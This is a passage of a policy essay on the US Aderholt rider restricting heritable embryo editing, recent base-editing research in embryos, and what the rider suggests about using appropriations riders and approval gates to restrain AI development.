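The original gene-editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which early embryos do badly. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used it on embryos with a mutation in the gene *EYS*, and Zimmer (2026) reports in the New York Times that the repair failed in about half of them. Some lost long stretches of DNA, and some lost the whole chromosome. A newer tool, the base editor, nicks only one strand and changes a single DNA letter.

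Egli's group compared the two tools in human embryos in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June. They targeted *PCSK9*, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin, because scientists had already studied how to edit these genes in other cells. They injected the editors into fertilised eggs, let the embryos grow for a few days, and examined the DNA of individual cells.

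When they injected the base editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells they sequenced had the intended change in both copies of *PCSK9*, 23% had it in one copy, and 16% had no change. They found no large deletions at the target sites, and the two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells they checked. When they used CRISPR-Cas9, about a third of their attempts to copy the target regions for analysis produced nothing, which suggests the DNA there was missing or broken.

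The form of the editor also affected how far the embryos developed. None of the 19 embryos that received it as RNA, which carries instructions for making the protein, got past the first few cell divisions. Of the 25 that received the finished protein after fertilisation, eight reached the later stages. The team also grew stem cells from some of the edited embryos.

Two problems stand in the way of clinical use. In seven of the nine embryos where the team could compare several cells, the edits differed between cells. A clinic usually tests a few cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, so it could approve an embryo whose other cells had the wrong edits. The editor also changed DNA in unintended places. When it targeted the haemoglobin genes, it altered 11 of the 14 suspect sites the researchers tested, and at the worst site about 37% of the DNA they read was changed. When it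 targeted *PCSK9*, they found only one altered site, with changes in less than 1% of the DNA read, so choosing targets carefully may solve much of this problem.

*Nature* published the study in September, with a less favourable finding about deletions. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* says large chromosomal deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR. In some experiments every cell of the embryo carried the intended edit, but Egli concluded that "it is currently not possible" to help parents this way safely, and he hoped the results would discourage people from trying.

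The rider did not stop this research, which took place in New York with money from the Czech Republic. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) reports that the institute's technology-transfer office funded the project for the first two years and a related foundation then took over. Dickey-Wicker has probably done more than the Aderholt rider to slow such work, because it keeps federal money out.

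### Would anyone have run an editing trial without the rider?

The rider has probably not blocked any editing trial that the FDA would have allowed. If Congress had never passed it and a company had applied in 2018 to transfer embryos edited with CRISPR-Cas9, the FDA would almost certainly have put the trial on hold. Jerabek and colleagues say that the tool could cause chromosome errors in up to half of an embryo's cells. Base editing is better, but Egli's own results would give the agency good reason to refuse a trial today.

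Most scientists would not have applied anyway. The organisers of the 2023 international summit on genome editing said that nobody had shown heritable editing to be safe and that the policy debate was unfinished. In 2025 three societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. Many other countries also forbid heritable editing, so a company leaving the United States would have had fewer places to go. Patents are another obstacle, as the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related tool called prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit modifying the human germline.

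These norms may be weakening. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes scientists' concern that the United States is becoming more accepting of editing to enhance embryos.

Medical demand is also small. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene for a recessive disease, on average one embryo in four will have the disease, and a clinic can test the embryos and transfer a healthy one. Editing helps most when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year would fit that description. The numbers are higher where a disease is common. A 2020 report by the American national academies of sciences and medicine and Britain's Royal Society suggested that sub-Saharan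 Africa might have thousands of couples in which both partners have sickle cell disease.

Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would eventually offer editing to couples who produce only a few embryos and may have no healthy one to choose. But clinics would have to edit these embryos before they could test them, so they would also edit healthy ones. Few patients would be eligible for editing to prevent disease, but enhancement could create a far larger market. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued that heritable editing is useful only for enhancement, because embryo testing already deals with nearly all serious genetic disease. He suggested that a well-funded group could transfer edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

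Professional norms do not stop everyone either. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese health regulations already prohibited this. A court convicted him of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

He Jiankui's case shows that scientific consensus is not enough to prevent heritable embryo editing, but the rider would not necessarily have stopped him, because he worked in secret. Someone who did the same in the United States would not apply to the FDA, so it would not matter whether the agency could accept an application. The main deterrent would be the penalties in the permanent drug law. The rider restrains people who are willing to ask permission, and so far they have had other good reasons to wait.

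The rider may itself have kept the technique unsafe. Investors have less reason to fund safety research when no American trial can follow, and companies might have started years earlier without the rider. But Preventive raised its $30 million while the rider was in force, and scientists developed base editing without needing a market in embryos. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" and allowed time for public discussion, though he also thinks that much inhibits that discussion.

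### What evidence would show that the rider did the work

The best evidence that the rider has prevented a trial would be one that the FDA would have allowed without it. For mitochondrial replacement, the Institute of Medicine's report and the British approvals come close to such evidence. For editing, a company would need to show that it could edit every cell of an embryo correctly, and the FDA or an independent panel would have to judge the risk acceptable. Public records will not settle whether the rider has blocked such a trial, because the FDA generally keeps applications confidential.

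Britain allowed mitochondrial replacement and children were born, while the United States blocked it and had no lawful births. No similar contrast exists for editing. If the rider were the main obstacle, one might expect trials in places such as the Emirates, where Long says the practice is legal, but none is known. Their absence is only weak evidence that the rider is not the main obstacle, because few places have both permissive laws and laboratories capable of the work.

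The rider lapsed for six weeks in 2025, and no sponsor seems to have used the lapse. This is weak evidence that the technique was not ready, because nobody could have known how long the lapse would last and a serious application takes years to prepare.

The companies' decisions may be more informative. Amato said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. If she is right, around the end of the decade the rider could begin to block trials that the FDA might otherwise allow. If Preventive then produced convincing safety data and opened a clinic abroad, internal documents citing American law as the reason would show that the rider had moved a trial. If it instead stayed in San Francisco with the same data to wait for Congress, the rider would have stopped a trial.

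## What the rider can and cannot show about restraining AI

People who want to slow AI development often hear that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Some reply by listing technologies that societies have held back, and these lists often include heritable editing.

### How AI writers use the germline example

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argues that society has paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and a footnote gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus or bacterium more dangerous in order to study it. Aguirre (2024),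 the institute's executive director, uses a similar list in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* to argue for hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI models.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues more broadly that restraint is ordinary. Her examples include the genetic manipulation of humans, which she says countries have barely pursued, without any explicit agreement, even though it would make them more competitive. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has also argued that societies have often held back technologies that looked useful.

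No AI governance text seems to discuss the Aderholt rider or the use of a spending bill to restrain a technology. Writers usually cite germline restraint in general, and the rider is the main form it takes in American law. The 2023 letter does not explain how any of its four pauses works. When critics asked for a precedent, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited a different one, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Scientists had halted some of their own experiments, and at Asilomar they drew up rules that let most of the work resume. The rider, by contrast, came from a legislator and contains no condition that would end it.

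Grace's claim about competitiveness is open to doubt. Heritable editing is not yet safe, and few patients need it. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives lack of medical need as one of three reasons to wait at least ten years. Countries that forgo heritable editing have therefore given up little so far. Mitochondrial replacement, which Britain licenses, is a better example of a useful technology forgone, but it would help only a small number of families.

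Another of Grace's examples is closer to the precedent that writers on AI need, because a regulator held back something valuable for decades. The FDA used its power over clinical trials to bar human testing of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example also shows how much harm excessive caution can do.

### US law has no comparable gate for AI models

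The rider stops embryo trials because sponsors already needed the FDA's permission to run them. But an American company can train and release an AI model without asking any federal agency for permission.

The government has set up a voluntary scheme instead. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give officials access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials finished the details in August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

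If Congress copied the rider and forbade agencies to spend money on reviewing these models, the reviews would stop but the releases would continue. The same would happen if it defunded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models under agreements with developers. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, reports that these agreements covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. A rule that treats applications as never received would have no effect, because no developer has to apply.

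In practice, the government has more control than this suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls this arrangement "soft compliance" and says companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. She is quoted in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

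The order to Anthropic came closest to a legal requirement for prior approval. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

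The nearest AI equivalent of the rider would be for the department to require a licence for every frontier model and for Congress then to bar it from processing applications. Foreign access would stop, much as embryo trials have. Development might even slow, because the June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, who presumably include some of the developers' own researchers. But a company could still train the model and sell it to Americans.

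The department could also lift the licence requirement whenever it chose. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department did so on 30 June, after 18 days. The FDA cannot lift the requirement for an IND, because that requirement is in permanent legislation.

Congress has considered two drafts that would give the government more power over AI models, but neither has become law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block a release it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would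 require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group said the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Restraining AI through a later spending bill would require permanent legislation that makes every release unlawful without clearance. If releases are instead lawful unless an official objects, defunding the official lets every release through. The first House version of the embryo rider had the same weakness.

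### The medical-marijuana rider works in the opposite direction

Another long-lived rider loosens a prohibition. Federal law makes selling marijuana a crime, but many states allow medical use. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop named states from carrying out their medical-marijuana laws. Marijuana Moment's *Congressional Committee Votes To Block Marijuana Rescheduling* reproduces the version in the House's fiscal 2027 bill. Like the Aderholt rider, that version begins by providing that "none of the funds" may go to a particular use.

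The leading case on the medical marijuana rider is *United States v. McIntosh* (2016, available on Justia). Defendants in ten consolidated cases asked a federal appeals court to end their prosecutions because of the rider. The court ruled that it barred the government from spending money to prosecute people who had complied with state law. Reason's *9th Circuit Says Feds May Not Prosecute State-Legal Medical Marijuana Suppliers* explains that the rider would not protect people who had not fully complied.

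Medical marijuana sellers who follow state law are still breaking federal law. The court pointed out that Congress "could appropriate funds for such prosecutions tomorrow". Brookings' *McIntosh decision limits DOJ powers but medical marijuana advocates should worry* adds that prosecutors could then charge people for earlier sales until the statute of limitations ran out. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical marijuana to a less restrictive legal category, but Congress has not replaced the rider with a permanent rule.

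The two riders have opposite effects because they restrict different officials. An embryo trial cannot start without permission from FDA staff, so stopping their work blocks the trial. Marijuana sellers are safer when prosecutors have no money to act against violations. An AI law built on duties and penalties would be open to the second kind of rider. If the Senate draft became law, for example, a later Congress could keep the duty of care in law but forbid spending to enforce it. For now, supporters of AI regulation probably have more to fear from appropriations riders than to gain from them.

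### Funding conditions that Congress has considered for AI

A funding condition can directly restrain the government's own use of AI. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to bar federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. No private company has a nuclear arsenal, so the ban would have covered every lawful American launch. It would not have restricted what companies build for other customers. The bill expired without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

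In 2025 Republicans tried to use federal money to limit state regulation of AI. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's rules for such bills require each provision to affect spending or revenue, so Republican senators rewrote the ban to make pausing these laws a condition of receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

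The condition would have restrained state regulators and left AI developers freer. Its effect would also have depended on how much each state needed the money, since a state could have kept its laws by giving up the grant. Sponsors cannot avoid the Aderholt rider by giving up federal money.

President Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). According to 高, the order raises the possibility of using federal grants as leverage to make states abandon their AI rules. Both 2026 drafts in Congress would instead override state laws directly, and the House draft would do so for three years.

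### How similar are embryo editing and AI?

In some ways AI looks easier to restrain than embryo editing. The Future of Life Institute said its proposed pause concerned "a very small pool of actors", whereas many fertility laboratories could attempt embryo editing, which takes far less equipment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how to prevent an AI catastrophe, notes that most frontier development takes place in the United States, so even a short domestic pause could have a large effect. It adds that a longer halt would need global enforcement.

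A large training run is also harder to hide than an embryo transfer, which looks like ordinary IVF. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few manufacturers can make. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says this concentration is a large part of what makes monitoring chips feasible. But it warns that better algorithms could greatly reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. More people could then build powerful models, and with less visible equipment.

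Some breaches are easier to reverse than others. Anthropic could switch off its models because it controlled the computers they ran on. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't recall the model. The White House's testing scheme leaves out such open-weight models, according to 高. The birth of an edited child can't be reversed either, but the edit spreads only over generations.

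The largest known investment in heritable editing is about $30 million, whereas Aguirre estimated in early 2024 that AI research was already receiving tens of billions of dollars a year. AI companies can therefore spend much more on fighting a restriction, but they disagree about which restrictions to oppose. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on models themselves.

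AI developers have no consensus comparable to the scientific one against heritable editing, though *The Law of Stop* describes some movement towards one. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed shared checkpoints as models become more capable, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. These employees and executives favour a way to slow down, but they are still building the technology.

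The biggest difference between embryo editing and AI is probably rivalry between countries. No government expects embryo editing to help it win a war, and any economic advantage would take a generation to appear. Governments expect military and commercial advantages from AI much sooner, and the June executive order gives "global AI dominance" as an aim. The Future of Life Institute argued that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, but that argument would not work for a restriction that Congress renewed for ten years.

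Embryo modification and AI development can both move abroad. Zhang needed only to send an embryo from New York to Mexico. A company cannot move a data centre so easily, but it may be able to rent computing power in another country, and it can send a finished model across a border as a file. Americans could also keep using foreign models during a ban on American developers.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that these differences make restraint harder but not impossible. Congress required FDA approval for ordinary drugs long before anyone could edit an embryo, and it could require similar approval for AI. Grace warns against treating every economic incentive as overwhelming. She points out that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

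The best reply from sceptics is that restraint on germline editing has not faced comparable opposition. The rider's opponents have been a few startups, some scientists and families affected by rare diseases. None had the money of an AI company or could claim that national security depended on their work. This seems right about the rider, which shows that Congress can keep an existing approval process closed for a decade when few powerful people want it open. Creating a new approval process against the wishes of rich companies would be much harder.

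### Would yearly renewal suit AI?

A rider can become law quickly. Aderholt's took six months from the House bill to Obama's signature because it was attached to funding that Congress had to pass. AI legislation has not been attached to a bill like that. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI planned for before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

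But most new riders fail. *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package*, from Rep. Bobby Scott's office, counts more than 140 riders that Republicans sought in one fiscal 2026 package and negotiators dropped. The count is partisan. Marijuana Moment reports that the same package kept the medical-marijuana rider. Established riders seem to have a large advantage over new ones, so the first year would be the hardest for supporters of an AI rider.

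After that, the clause might receive too little attention. The marijuana rider suggests that Congress can renew a clause every year and still fail to update it. Nebraska's voters legalised medical marijuana in 2024, but the fiscal 2026 act left Nebraska off its list of protected states, and Marijuana Moment could not find out why. The House added Nebraska to its bill for the following year.

An outdated clause would be a bigger problem for AI than it has been for embryos. "Heritable genetic modification" means much the same now as it did in 2015. An AI rule might apply to models above a set amount of training computation, and Aguirre put GPT-4 at roughly 10²⁵ operations. If Congress repeated that number in each year's bill, the rule would soon cover models that nobody considered advanced, and more efficient methods would let developers build dangerous ones below the limit.

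A lapse would also matter more for a rider on AI. No sponsor seems to have used the Aderholt rider's six-week lapse in 2025, and Congress closed that gap retroactively. But a developer with a finished model could publish its weights in a day, and no law could retrieve a model that people had already downloaded. A permanent law would have to keep the basic prohibition in force whenever the yearly rider expired, as the drug law did for embryos.

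Another difficulty is how to end the restriction. *The Law of Stop* criticises current provisions for halting AI for almost entirely neglecting how to reopen in stages as evidence comes in. The Aderholt rider has the same fault, since it would treat a sponsor with excellent safety data the same as one with none. Many people who want to pause AI see the pause as time to make AI safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting a halt once there is justified confidence that further development will not cause a catastrophe. To follow that proposal, Congress would have to decide what evidence is enough and who should judge it, which it has never done for embryo editing.
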